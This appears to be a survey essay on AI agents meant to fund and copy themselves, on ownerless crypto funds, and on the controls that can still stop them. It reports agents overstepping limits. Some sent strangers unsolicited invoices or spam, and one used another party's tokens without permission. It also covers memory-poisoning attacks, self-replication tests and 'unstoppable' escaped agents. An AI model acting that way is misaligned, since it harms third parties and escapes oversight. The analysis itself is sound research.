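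The paper concludes that the experiment did not achieve open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new forms. Five generations and 14 agents would be too few to show it anyway. All the agents used the same language model, and changing their settings could not make that model smarter.

Spore.fun came closest to ownerless capital in its rules about gains, since leftover money was supposed to go to other agents. Humans always had some control through the kill switch and the patches. No company or foundation appears to have held the wallets for the agents, so legal title probably belonged to the developers or to Phala. Almost all the money came from people who hoped to resell their coins at a higher price.

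### A contract that sold pictures to copy itself

An older project had agents that sold a product. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami wrote it in 2022 and described it in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024). Each agent is a smart contract with its own balance of ether. It follows fixed rules and does not use an AI model. The contract stores a set of numbers, its "genome", and uses them to draw a colored, tree-like figure. It sells these pictures as NFTs to anyone who pays more than its asking price. Once it has saved enough ether, it creates a copy of itself with a slightly different genome, so the copy draws different pictures.

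Ethereum contracts cannot start a transaction on their own, so someone has to trigger them. Masumori and colleagues solved this by having the contract pay whoever triggers it. If triggering it costs $2 in network fees, for example, the contract might pay $2.50, which gives strangers a reason to keep checking on it. They choose when to trigger the contract but cannot give it instructions.

To save fees, each copy stores only its own genome and balance and runs code from one shared program. A flaw in that program would affect every copy at once. The Parity wallets froze in 2017 because they also depended on shared code.

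The contracts would cost less to maintain than Spore's agents. A Spore agent has to rent a server even when nobody is buying, and it stops when the money runs out. A contract without ether does nothing, but it stays on the blockchain at no cost and can resume if someone buys a picture years later. It also doesn't need an X account or a sealed processor, since it has no private key to steal.

This is one of the clearest designs for capital without a human controller. Masumori and colleagues expected to have no control over the contracts after releasing them, and planned to offer services such as a sales website on the same terms as anyone else. No human would be entitled to the surplus, which would go into making copies. A court could still decide that the creators hold legal title to the ether, as it could for any fund with no beneficiary.

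However, Masumori and colleagues tested the system only on Rinkeby, a practice version of Ethereum whose currency had no market value. The family grew to 225 contracts, so the copying worked, but the test could not show whether anyone would pay real money for the pictures. They planned to move the system to the main network, but the paper reports no results from there.

Selection in this system also depends on what people like, because the contracts with the most popular pictures can make the most copies. Suzuki describes human purchases as the system's measure of fitness. But buyers pay the contract itself, much as collectors pay Botto, so income directly affects selection.

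Making copies may not be a good investment, though. If collectors spend 9 ether a month on the pictures from 9 contracts, each contract earns 1 ether on average. If the family grows to 225 contracts and collectors still spend 9 ether, each earns 0.04 ether, and the family has paid for 216 copies without earning any more. The copies pay off only if their new designs attract buyers who would not have bought the old ones. Spore's children had a similar problem, because each new coin competed with its relatives for the same speculators.

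## Agents set to earn their own running costs

The three researchers who wrote the picture-selling contract later tried a similar idea with AI agents that had real bills to pay. In March 2026, they and two colleagues started OpenLife, in which six agents had limited computing budgets and would stop when the money ran out. None of the agents earned enough to keep going, so the researchers gave them an allowance. The first agent, sami, had earned about $80 by early August, while its running costs were probably close to $1,900.

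### OpenLife's six agents

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' first twelve weeks. The team built them on OpenClaw, an open-source program that starts a language model on a schedule and connects it to websites, chat services and other tools. The model remembers nothing between sessions, so the program gives it files about its identity and past at the start of each one. The team added a long-term memory and a budget. Each call to the model reduced the balance, and an agent with nothing left counted as dead.

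Two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4, a smaller model on a local machine. The researchers gave them no task except to stay alive. They opened accounts for the agents, repaired breakdowns and made requested technical changes, but left daily decisions to the agents.

OpenClaw's standard instructions describe the agent as an assistant that has no goals of its own and should not try to preserve itself or acquire resources. Masumori and colleagues removed these lines in late April and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then did much more unprompted. The team was changing other parts of the system in the same weeks, so they cannot say how much of the increase came from the new instructions. The extra activity did not earn enough to cover the agents' running costs.

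At first the agents woke every five minutes, even at night, and spent most of their daily budget on starting up and going back to sleep. On its fourth day, sami reported that starting 14 sessions at $0.73 each had cost $10.22, half the day's budget, before it had done any work. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

### What the agents tried

A post from those first days, sami openlife's *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026), lists two attempts to earn money. The agent submitted code for four bounties (cash prizes for solving programming problems) worth $375 in total. Each had more than 30 other entries, and the page offering them then disappeared. The agent also bid on four jobs at NEAR Agent Market, a site where AI agents offer their services for cryptocurrency.

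All the agent's bids there failed, according to samiopenlife in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. According to the same post, the agent also tried to build an audience by writing, but the programming site dev.to banned its account after about a month, the Japanese site Zenn suspended another, and a third site limited how often it could post. It also advertised itself on ClawGig, another job site for agents, and got no work.

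As money ran short, the agents spent less and changed their approach. Readers mostly ignored their frequent posts, and at least one reader called the posts "slop", so the agents wrote fewer and tried to make them more distinctive. They also worked together more. For example, when one agent found that a job marketplace was a scam, the others received a warning.

The agents were also easy targets. The agent liv accepted a software key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. No serious harm followed, but an agent with a crypto wallet could lose all its funds this way. The agents then began keeping a trust rating for each contact.

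Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of income. First, the internet is built for people. Websites ask for phone numbers and use puzzles to block software, so an agent has trouble opening an account or getting paid. Second, the agents were much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work. They produced a great deal that nobody had asked to buy, including more than a thousand pieces of music by one agent.

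### Sami's income and costs

In June, sami compiled its essays into a short book, *Living AI*, and put it on sale for $5. A stranger bought a copy mid-month. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had set. In its posts, sami also mentions $50 for building a chatbot in its second week. The researchers may have left this out because someone on the team arranged the job, but it is unclear who the client was.

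The agent's bookkeeping is not very reliable. Its figure of $2,370 for 79 days is based on a budget of $30 a day, but an earlier post by samiopenlife, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, gives half that. The research paper also describes an allowance of $15 a day, starting on May 9, after a starting balance of $600. On that basis, sami had cost about $1,155 by June 14. If all six agents had the same budgets, they cost up to $6,900 together.

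The book and its two sequels sold slowly. The buyer from June 14 also bought the second volume in July and the third on August 2, bringing the total to six copies and $30 (samiopenlife, 2026, *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*). If the allowance continued until then, the agent had cost about $1,890 and earned $80, or around 4 cents for each dollar spent. In *What It's Like When the Numbers Jump*, samiopenlife later reported ten sales and $50 in book income, which would cover a little over three days of the agent's costs.

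To cover $15 a day, sami would have to sell three copies every day, before the sales platform took its fee. In the seven weeks to August 2 it sold six copies. The comparison also leaves out the researchers' labor. At $40 an hour, one hour spent repairing the agent would cost as much as eight sales bring in.

Researchers controlled OpenLife throughout. They set the budgets, watched what the agents did and could stop any of them. The researchers probably also owned whatever the agents earned, but there was no surplus to reinvest or pay out.

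### Seven agents with bank accounts

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the start-up Bottleneck Labs removed many of the obstacles that OpenLife's agents had met. In summer 2026 it gave each of seven AI models a Mac computer, an email address and a bank account with $300. The models could take card payments through Stripe, a payment company, and had a browser that could get past the usual checks for bots. Each was told to make as much money as it could and had 72 hours to do so.

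The agents earned nothing from customers. The only payment was $5 that one agent made to itself. They sent 2,797 emails, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. They spent about $360 from their accounts, while running the language models cost about $2,800, almost nine-tenths of the total.

An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked software for faults. When email companies blocked its advertising, it sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Another agent, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, offered to rewrite résumés and sent so many messages to job seekers that one of them complained on a public forum. It also sent $81 in unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

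Three days is a short time to start a business, and many human founders would also have earned nothing. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing phone app instead. In 24 hours the app went from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue, and the company lost $447. The agent improved the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise it.

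*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model used someone else's tokens without permission to pay fees on a test version of Ethereum. The tokens had little value, but an agent that takes money can appear to support itself while producing nothing.

### Customers who pay for the novelty

In September 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted an email from a 12-day-old AI agent seeking paid work to cover its running costs. More than a million people saw the post. The agent ran on iLands, a platform where agents pay for their activity in credits. When an agent runs out of credits, it becomes inactive until it gets more.

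In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026), a podcast host who saw the post, describes contacting some of these agents. An agent called Sarah Kelly wrote him an article for $5 and added to it for another $3. According to the article, a thousand credits cost about a dollar, and a day of activity uses between a few hundred and a few thousand. If iLands took no cut, $8 would have kept the agent running for between a few days and a few weeks.

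By this measure Sarah Kelly did far better than sami, but its credits may not reflect what the computing really costs. iLands sets the price and, to attract users, could be charging less than it spends. The agent's earlier credits came from gifts and from jobs on the platform.

Both agents sold writing about what it is like to be an AI agent. Bronsdon replied because he was curious about that, but probably too few readers share his curiosity to support thousands of agents with the same story. Another iLands agent offered him a more ordinary product, theme music for his podcast, for $25, and he had not decided whether to buy it.

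Some developers hope that agents will do much more. Conway Research released an open-source agent called the Automaton, which is supposed to fund itself, improve its own code and make copies of itself. Its rule is the same as OpenLife's: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The project's creator has been buying servers for automatons to run on, and so may earn money from the agents even if they make no profit, as Phala could from Spore.fun's agents. There seems to be no reliable record of what any automaton has earned.

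### Lobstar Wilde

Speculators have paid agents far more than customers have. On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in Solana's currency and told it to turn the money into $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes how strangers soon created a memecoin named LOBSTAR. They gave the agent 5 percent of the supply and arranged for its wallet to collect fees when people traded the coin.

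Lobstar Wilde regularly sent small amounts to people who asked for help. One X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, for treatment. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR tokens, about 53 million.

Pash blamed a crash. After he restarted the agent, it still had its notes but not the conversation in which it had learned about the gift from strangers. It bought some tokens to give away, and when it checked its balance and found more than 50 million, it treated them all as the new purchase and sent them. Nobody could reverse the payment. The OECD's public database of AI incidents also lists the case, as *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026).

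SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000, while ForkLog put them at about $250,000. The recipient sold them within fifteen minutes for around $40,000. As with Truth Terminal's tokens, the quoted value was a poor guide to how much cash a seller could get.

The mistake made the coin famous, and people traded about $42 million of it in a day. By the end of the weekend, the agent's wallet had reportedly passed $300,000. SolanaFloor attributes the increase to trading fees and renewed interest in the coin. It is unclear whether the agent's own trades made or lost money. If the wallet's contents could be sold at that value, they would cover an allowance like sami's for more than 50 years. Lobstar Wilde may have secured its running costs without finding a customer, though Pash could still restart it, change it or presumably take the money back.

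Suppose instead that a company's agent trades for clients. It manages $10 million in deposits, earns a return of 5 percent and charges a fee of 1 percent of the deposits. The clients receive $400,000 and can withdraw their money at any time, and the company keeps the other $100,000. The agent controls 200 times as much money as Pash gave Lobstar Wilde but keeps none of it. Totals for AI-managed deposits therefore measure how much people trust such agents with their savings, not whether the agents can support themselves.

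### How software pays software

The documented sales to customers mostly went through ordinary payment companies. Sami's books were on Gumroad, an online shop, and Bronsdon paid by credit card. These companies deal with people and businesses, so an agent usually needs a human to open an account.

Cards also work badly for very small payments. Stripe's standard charge in the United States is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*). If an agent buys a weather forecast for one cent, the fee is thirty times the price.

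A payment standard called x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase developed, avoids this by using stablecoins. It takes its name from a long-unused web code, 402, which means "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) sets out the steps. For the weather forecast, they would be:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and an address for the payment.
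3. The agent signs an authorization for one cent in USDC, Circle's stablecoin, and sends its request again.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on the blockchain and covers the network fee.
5. The server sends the forecast.

An agent with a wallet can buy data, access to AI models and computing without a bank account, and can sell its own services in the same way. It still depends on companies. One facilitator handles about 64 percent of x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, and Circle can freeze the coins it issues.

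### How much of the traffic is real

One estimate, which *Hardening x402* (2026) repeats, put x402 payments at $600 million a year in early 2026. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments recorded on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. Payments on Solana added another $9 million. At an annual rate, the two come to about $69 million, less than an eighth of the estimate.

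Most of those payments did not go from a buyer to an independent seller. Some projects reward activity, and people can pay themselves almost for free because the facilitator covers the network fee. Someone could put $50 in a wallet, make 5,000 one-cent payments to a second wallet they own, send the $50 back and start again. After a hundred rounds, the blockchain would show 500,000 one-cent payments totaling $5,000, even though nobody had sold anything.

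Ling and colleagues looked for this by tracing where each wallet's money came from and where it went afterwards. They sorted the payments on Base into three groups:

| | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
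| Unattributed: no link found | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98 percent of the money to the wallet that had funded them.

The internal payments might include some real trade. A company that holds money for many customers' agents may move it between its own wallets when those customers buy something, and the blockchain shows only the transfers. The unattributed payments are also hard to interpret, because Ling and colleagues may have missed links between wallets. They could trace only $187,861 of these payments to services in Coinbase's public catalog, and they conclude that genuine independent trade was worth between that amount and $20.3 million over nine months.

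The catalog had more than 25,000 listings for Base, but these led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The median seller that had received any payment had earned $3.96 in total.

In later data covering the 30 days up to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments on Base worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. The monthly value was roughly a seventh of the average in the earlier study, although the two teams used slightly different methods. The 84,314 sellers received an average of $7.58 each, compared with Sami's allowance of $450 for the same period. The $639,049 total presumably includes people paying themselves.

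Even a real purchase does not show that an agent covers its running costs from its own income. The buyer may be a company's software spending the company's money, and the seller may be a firm with human owners.

Agents can also produce a lot of work when they earn something other than money. On EvoMap, a network where agents share instructions for solving problems, they receive platform credits when the network promotes their contributions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, examined about 1.5 million contributions from 128,000 agents and found that other agents had never used 98 percent of them, a rate that would bankrupt a business that relied on sales. Agents published in bulk because the credits came mainly from publishing.

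### Finishing a project and making a profit

AI systems have become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests them on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

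None of the agents in the OpenLife or Bottleneck Labs tests used that model, so newer agents might earn more. But the index skips the stage where those agents got stuck. It gives the AI a project with a description and the necessary files, so the AI does not have to find a client, agree on a price or persuade anyone to trust it. Bottleneck Labs' agents set up services within hours but failed to find a single paying customer.

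The index also does not subtract the cost of the work. Suppose an agent takes on ten projects at $200 each and clients accept four, paying it $800. If each attempt costs $50 in computing, the agent has $300 left, but at $100 an attempt it loses $200. The other six clients are dissatisfied and may leave bad reviews or ask for corrections, which would add to the agent's costs. An agent that could recognize and turn down hopeless projects might do better with the same score.

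Competition could remove much of an agent's remaining profit. A client who likes an agent's work can often rent the same model directly and pay only for the computing. Other agents can also use that model and undercut one another until the price of a project barely covers the cost of doing it. To keep a margin, an agent would need something its rivals lack, such as private data, a reputation or repeat customers.

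## What an AI-run fund would need to survive and grow

The agent sami kept running because researchers paid its bills. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe what an AI system would need to keep running without such help, which they expect to become possible soon. An agent that paid its own bills could still have its money stolen, and the owners of its computers could still turn them off.

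### Covering the running costs

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can get and spend the resources it needs to keep running and can plan and act online without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on accounts that a sponsor provides | The sponsor |
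| 2. Self-funding | Also earn enough to cover its costs | Its host, or a company that holds one of its accounts |
| 3. Replicating | Also pay for new copies of itself | No single company, at least not easily |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods and code as conditions change | As for level 3, but the agent copes better with change |

At level 3, a family of agents lasts if new copies start working faster than people take the old ones down. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has reached level 4. Spore.fun's agents do not fit neatly at any level, because they produced offspring before any of them had a business, and the developers could shut them all down.

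An agent reaches level 2 when it meets a break-even condition over some period, such as a week:

*expected revenue ≥ AI model use + tools and outside services + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Suppose an agent translates documents and expects to earn $200 a week. It pays $90 for the AI model, $20 for tools, $25 for a server and $5 in transaction fees, which leaves $60. But if redoing bad translations costs another $70, the agent loses $10 a week. An agent that breaks even on average still needs a reserve, because three weeks without customers could bankrupt it.

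An agent can meet the condition without customers if interest on its savings covers its costs. At the 3.6 percent a year that Sky's savings contract paid in mid-2026, about $152,000 would cover sami's allowance of $15 a day indefinitely, as long as costs and the interest rate stayed the same. Truth Terminal's wallet probably received many times that amount from its Fartcoin sale. One lucky gift can therefore make an agent self-funding, even if it never learns to earn money.

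Qu and colleagues have little evidence of agents that live on their earnings. They mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post before costs. The Remote Labor Index score they cite is out of date, but the other obstacles they list remain. Small errors early in a long job can ruin the result, and an agent that rewrites its own methods may get worse at things it used to do well. They also note a lack of tests that measure an agent's revenue and costs together. Some models now cost only about a dollar an hour to run, but that is still about $24 a day for an agent that works around the clock.

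### What the developer gets

When an agent makes copies of itself, someone has to decide who keeps what the copies earn. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- **Shared wallet.** All the copies pay into and draw on one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can take money out, and can stop the copies from multiplying by emptying it.
- **Dual wallet.** Each copy has a private wallet for its own costs and a second one that it shares with the developer. When the private balance passes a set limit, the copy sends part of the surplus to the shared wallet, as a kind of tax. With a limit of $1,000 and a tax of 50 percent, a copy with $1,400 would send $200.
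- **Independent wallets.** Each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer has neither control nor income.

They expect shared and dual wallets to come first because those pay the developer, and most people who spend money building and testing an agent will want a return. Some might still release agents with independent wallets as an experiment, much as people released Bitcoin and the early World Wide Web without a plan to profit.

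The projects so far fit this prediction. Botto pays its members, and Phala stood to collect rent from Spore's agents. If the pattern holds, a human will be entitled to at least some of the gains of the first self-funding agents, and will also control the money if the wallet is shared. Only independent wallets would remove both the human's control and the claim to the gains, and even then the developer would probably still be the legal owner.

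### Reinvesting everything

A fund that pays nothing out can grow faster than one that pays its owners. Suppose funds A and B both earn 6 percent a year, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of losing everything, for example to a hacker. A reinvests all its earnings, while B pays half to its owners and reinvests the rest.

On average, A's capital is multiplied by 1.06 × 0.99, or 1.0494, each year, and B's by 1.03 × 0.99, or 1.0197. After 20 years, the expected capital is 2.62 times the starting amount for A and 1.48 times for B. B's owners will also have received payouts worth about 72 percent of the starting capital, on average, which they can spend or invest elsewhere.

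The result changes if A is riskier, as an AI-run fund with no human in charge might well be.

| Fund | Yearly chance of total loss | Expected capital after 20 years | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reinvests 6% | 1% | 2.62 | 82% |
| B, reinvests 3% | 1% | 1.48 | 82% |
| A, reinvests 6% | 10% | 0.39 | 12% |

At a yearly risk of 10 percent, a hundred funds like A would together have 39 percent of their original capital left after 20 years. But about a dozen would survive, each with more than triple its original capital, and anyone who looked only at those would think the method worked. A loses its lead over B once A's yearly risk passes 3.8 percent, and above 5.7 percent A's expected capital shrinks.

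Even without the extra risk, ownerless funds like A would take about 160 years to grow from 1 percent of all capital to half, if the other 99 percent grew like B. A's advantage comes from paying nothing out, rather than from having no owners. A company with shareholders grows just as fast if it never pays them, although they may eventually decide to take money out, as Sky's token holders could.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose economic influence even if no ownerless funds existed. Workers have some power over how an economy runs because it needs their labor, and that power would fade if AI systems did most of the work. Qu and colleagues imagine agents becoming "capital owners" that hire people for physical jobs through sites such as RentaHuman. A fund with no human claimants would further reduce people's economic influence, because they would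 lose profits as well as wages.

### How often the money is lost

For money in large, well-established blockchain programs, a yearly risk of 1 percent seems about right, or even a little high. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that thefts from financial programs in 2025 came to about 0.42 percent of deposits on Ethereum and Solana, and 0.33 percent on BNB Chain. Lending programs lost even less. BeInCrypto's *DeFi Lending Hacks Now Cost Users Just $3 for Every $10,000 Locked* reports thefts of $30.9 million in the year to May 2026, or 0.03 percent of average deposits of $99.6 billion.

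Both figures leave out some large losses. Immunefi, which sells security services, excludes thefts from exchanges, and the lending figure excludes losses from bridges, the programs that move tokens between blockchains. The rates are also averages over all deposits, so a fund that kept everything in one small program could face a much higher risk.

*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) lists 135 incidents in the first half of 2026, with losses totaling $940 million. That is more than the $680 million Immunefi reported for all of 2025, though the two may count incidents differently. Attacks on Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol accounted for $577 million. At least half of the incidents involved projects that had undergone a public security audit, and these incidents made up more than three-quarters of the losses, perhaps because bigger projects are more likely to pay for audits.

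Many thieves go after keys and the people who hold them. Stolen private keys account for 44 percent of everything taken since 2016, according to DefiLlama. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), which covers 218 incidents over four years, attributes 24 percent of losses to stolen keys and another 19.5 percent to phishing and similar tricks. If nobody could read an agent's key, a thief would have no employee to fool, but could try to fool the agent instead. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted false information in the memory of agents built on Eliza, and the agents then made unauthorized transfers.

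There does not seem to be a published theft rate for agents' wallets, but several counts show how often agents and their tokens fade:

- All 13 descendants of Spore.fun's first agent stopped within five months.
- *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) followed 275 tokens from AI-agent projects and found that 195 of them, or 71 percent, still traded at a later count. In its larger sample of 979 tokens, 39 percent had a total value below $100,000.
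- *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined agents in a public registry on Ethereum and related blockchains. It classes 0.9 percent as genuine. Almost all the rest were empty entries or copies of a template that hardly anyone touched after registration.
- ai16z's fund had $22.9 million in assets at its peak, according to Allen and colleagues. By November 30, 2025, it had $138,957, as Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, report.

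An agent can outlast its token, and people may have spent some of ai16z's money rather than lost it. DAOs with more members may also last longer, since *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) cites a study in which those with more than 20 token holders were more likely to persist. Still, these counts suggest that most agents so far have faced a risk much closer to fund A's 10 percent than to 1 percent, and some have faced far more.

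### Whether an agent could earn 6 percent

The return in the example may also be too high for an agent that trades. The team behind Eliza told Yu and colleagues that the language models agents run on "cannot trade well" without human insight. Yu and colleagues also cite a four-month test in which most AI agents did no better than someone who bought stocks and held them. Newer models may trade better, but they will often be trading against each other.

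Agents that trade on a blockchain have another problem, which Allen and colleagues call the "CoinAlg Bind". If everyone can see an agent's strategy, others will trade ahead of it. For example, people who know the agent is about to buy $1 million of a token can buy first, then sell to it at a profit as its purchase pushes the price up. Keeping the strategy secret prevents this, but whoever built or hosts the agent may still know the strategy and exploit it. Ordinary investment funds rely on regulators to punish insiders who do this, but an ownerless fund may have nobody to file a complaint.

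Yu and colleagues studied 11 agent treasuries that had paper gains of more than $30 million. The 925,323 people who held the agents' tokens lost $191.7 million in total, while the top 1 percent of wallets took 81 percent of all gains. A treasury that grows because late buyers overpay for tokens will have trouble finding new buyers every year.

A fund could put its money in a savings contract instead of trading. At 3.6 percent a year, with a 0.42 percent yearly chance of total loss, its expected capital after 20 years would be about 1.9 times the starting amount, before inflation. This is a slow but plausible way for an ownerless fund to grow, though a simple program could deposit the money and leave it there without any AI.

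### What a wallet adds to an agent

Allen and colleagues argue that a crypto wallet lets an AI agent pay without a person approving each payment, but does not make the agent independent. People can still turn off its servers or the AI model it uses. Companies that make these wallets often claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own, which Allen and colleagues consider a misconception. Automating payments does not require a blockchain either, since software can also pay through ordinary banks, though a bank can turn an agent away.

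Outsiders often cannot tell whether a wallet is automated. Yu and colleagues surveyed ten prominent projects and found that only three traded with pooled money. Four of the ten had public addresses, but the researchers could not confirm for any of them that software had made the trades, because a blockchain does not show who signed a payment.

Allen and colleagues also warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody could shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from the system meant to contain it. They describe this as a future danger that would require much more than a wallet. They note that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In tests, models have made working copies of themselves on a machine they were already using, but could not complete the whole process on outside servers,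 partly because of identity checks. Allen and colleagues consider how to find and stop such an agent an open research question.

Qu and colleagues are more confident that self-sovereign agents will appear, and they answer several objections, including that agents cost more than they earn. They reply that an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow type of work, or only some of the time, and that running costs keep falling. But its competitors' costs would fall too.

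They also reply to the argument that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents. They think central control will make the agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because no single company or country controls all the world's computers. They also argue that legal threats depend on the authorities being able to find an owner, and that some people will release agents out of curiosity, ideology or malice whatever the penalty. Tornado Cash gives some support to both sides, since courts convicted two of its developers but the pools they had released kept running.

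Lastly, Qu and colleagues argue that even a few such agents could matter a lot, as early computer viruses did. The comparison may hold for the harm they could cause, but viruses did not have to make a profit. An agent that earns money only now and then, and loses accounts and customers whenever a company identifies it, would probably be a poor investor. The replies from Qu and colleagues make a better case that such an agent could exist than that it could become rich.

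### Where people can still step in

An AI-run fund relies on people who provide its model, computers and money, and each of them has some power over it.

Companies that rent out AI models can close an agent's account. An agent can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. But it then has to pay for hardware and give up the strongest models, which their developers do not publish. Allen and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, can run on 16 high-end processors. At $2 an hour each, these would cost the agent $768 a day, even when it had no work. A company with thousands of customers can spread that cost among them. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but would probably also earn less.

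**Hosts.** Whoever owns the computer an agent runs on can switch it off. Decentralized computing networks, such as Akash, let many owners rent out their processors, so no one company controls all the machines, though each owner can still switch off their own. The networks advertise savings of 50 to 85 percent compared with traditional cloud providers. Allen and colleagues warn that these prices can mislead, because the machines exchange data over the public internet, and a job that needs many of them can take longer and end up costing more. The networks are best suited to running a trained model on work that isn't urgent. Training a large model on them is much harder, so an agent would still depend on an AI developer for the better models it needs to keep up with competitors.

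The stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can freeze the tokens they issue, regardless of which model the agent uses or where that model runs. A fund that held ether would avoid this risk, but its savings could lose half their value in a few months, as Botto's did, while it still had bills to pay in dollars.

An AI-run fund needs someone to convert its crypto into dollars for suppliers who want them, and regulators concentrate on the exchanges that do this. Under US guidance from 2013, a business that exchanges cryptocurrency for others counts as a money transmitter, while a person who only spends their own does not. The fund could deal only with suppliers who take crypto, but it would have fewer to choose from and might pay more.

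**The people who run the blockchain** can agree to change the ledger, as happened on Ethereum after the attack on The DAO, but they are unlikely to do so for a small fund.

Most of these people can stop an agent but cannot spend its money. If a host destroys the only copy of a private key, the agent's coins become as unreachable as James Howells's. Open-weight models and decentralized computing weaken the controls over the agent's work but not those over its money. The power to freeze stablecoins is probably the most useful control over an AI-run fund that might grow large, because it works even when nobody can find the agent's computers.

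### Spending limits

Most people who give an agent money will want to keep control of it. For them, *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes software that sits between an agent and its private key, meant to make agents "economically capable but never economically sovereign".

The software checks each payment against eight rules that the owner sets. They cover the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether the agent has paid this recipient before, how much money would be left, and the total budget. If a payment breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the owner to decide. Raising a spending limit requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. The owner can freeze the agent at any time.

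In one of Wang's sample policies, an agent can spend up to 100 units per payment and 500 per day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Rules like these would have caught Lobstar Wilde's mistake, because the agent would have needed Nik Pash's approval to send a stranger its whole stock of LOBSTAR. They protect less well against a series of small payments. Someone who hijacked the agent could spend the day's 500 units in minutes with five payments of 100, although only to recipients the owner had approved.

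The protection works only if the agent cannot use the key to sign payments without going through the checks. Wang plans to test the system on 1,000 improper requests and 500 legitimate ones, and aims to block at least 90 percent of the improper requests while holding up no more than 5 percent of the legitimate ones. Wang has not yet published results. If 5 percent of legitimate payments were held up, an agent that makes 200 of them a day would interrupt its owner ten times a day, and a busy owner might tire of reviewing payments and start approving everything.

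Allen and colleagues also favor limits of this kind, including "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly speeds up. They argue that ratings and reputations are not enough, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. But these tools keep a human in control only when the developer wants one, and someone creating an ownerless fund would leave them out.

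### Assets that a court could seize

If an agent with no human controller causes harm, its victims need someone to sue. Qu and colleagues suggest giving such agents limited legal personality, like a company's, for practical reasons and without the rights of a human being. People could then sue the agent, a court could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

Suppose an agent has to post a $50,000 bond with a trustee before it can do business. It then causes $30,000 of damage, and a court orders the trustee to pay the victim from the bond. Without the bond, the victim might win the case but be unable to collect, because nobody could open the wallet holding the agent's savings.

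Qu and colleagues warn that if an agent had full legal personality, developers could keep the profits while the agent took the risks and the blame. They therefore want people who help launch an agent, or who benefit from it, to remain liable too, especially if they left out required safeguards.

The proposal would settle who owns the agent's money by making the agent the owner. The money would then have no human owner, which is what Ohio's bill is meant to prevent, but courts would have more control over it than they do now. Like spending limits, the proposal would work only if developers cooperated. An agent that never registered would have no bond to seize, though banks and large customers could refuse to deal with it.

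### Agents that outlive their owners

A fund can also lose its human controller unintentionally, when its owner dies. Blockchains don't register deaths, so the owner's agent keeps trading for as long as it can pay its bills. Hu and Fangting (2026) argue in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that the death removes the person who would have noticed and corrected the agent's mistakes. The agent's behavior may then drift toward whatever keeps it funded. They call such agents "feral". A feral agent normally belongs to the owner's heirs, who may not know it exists.

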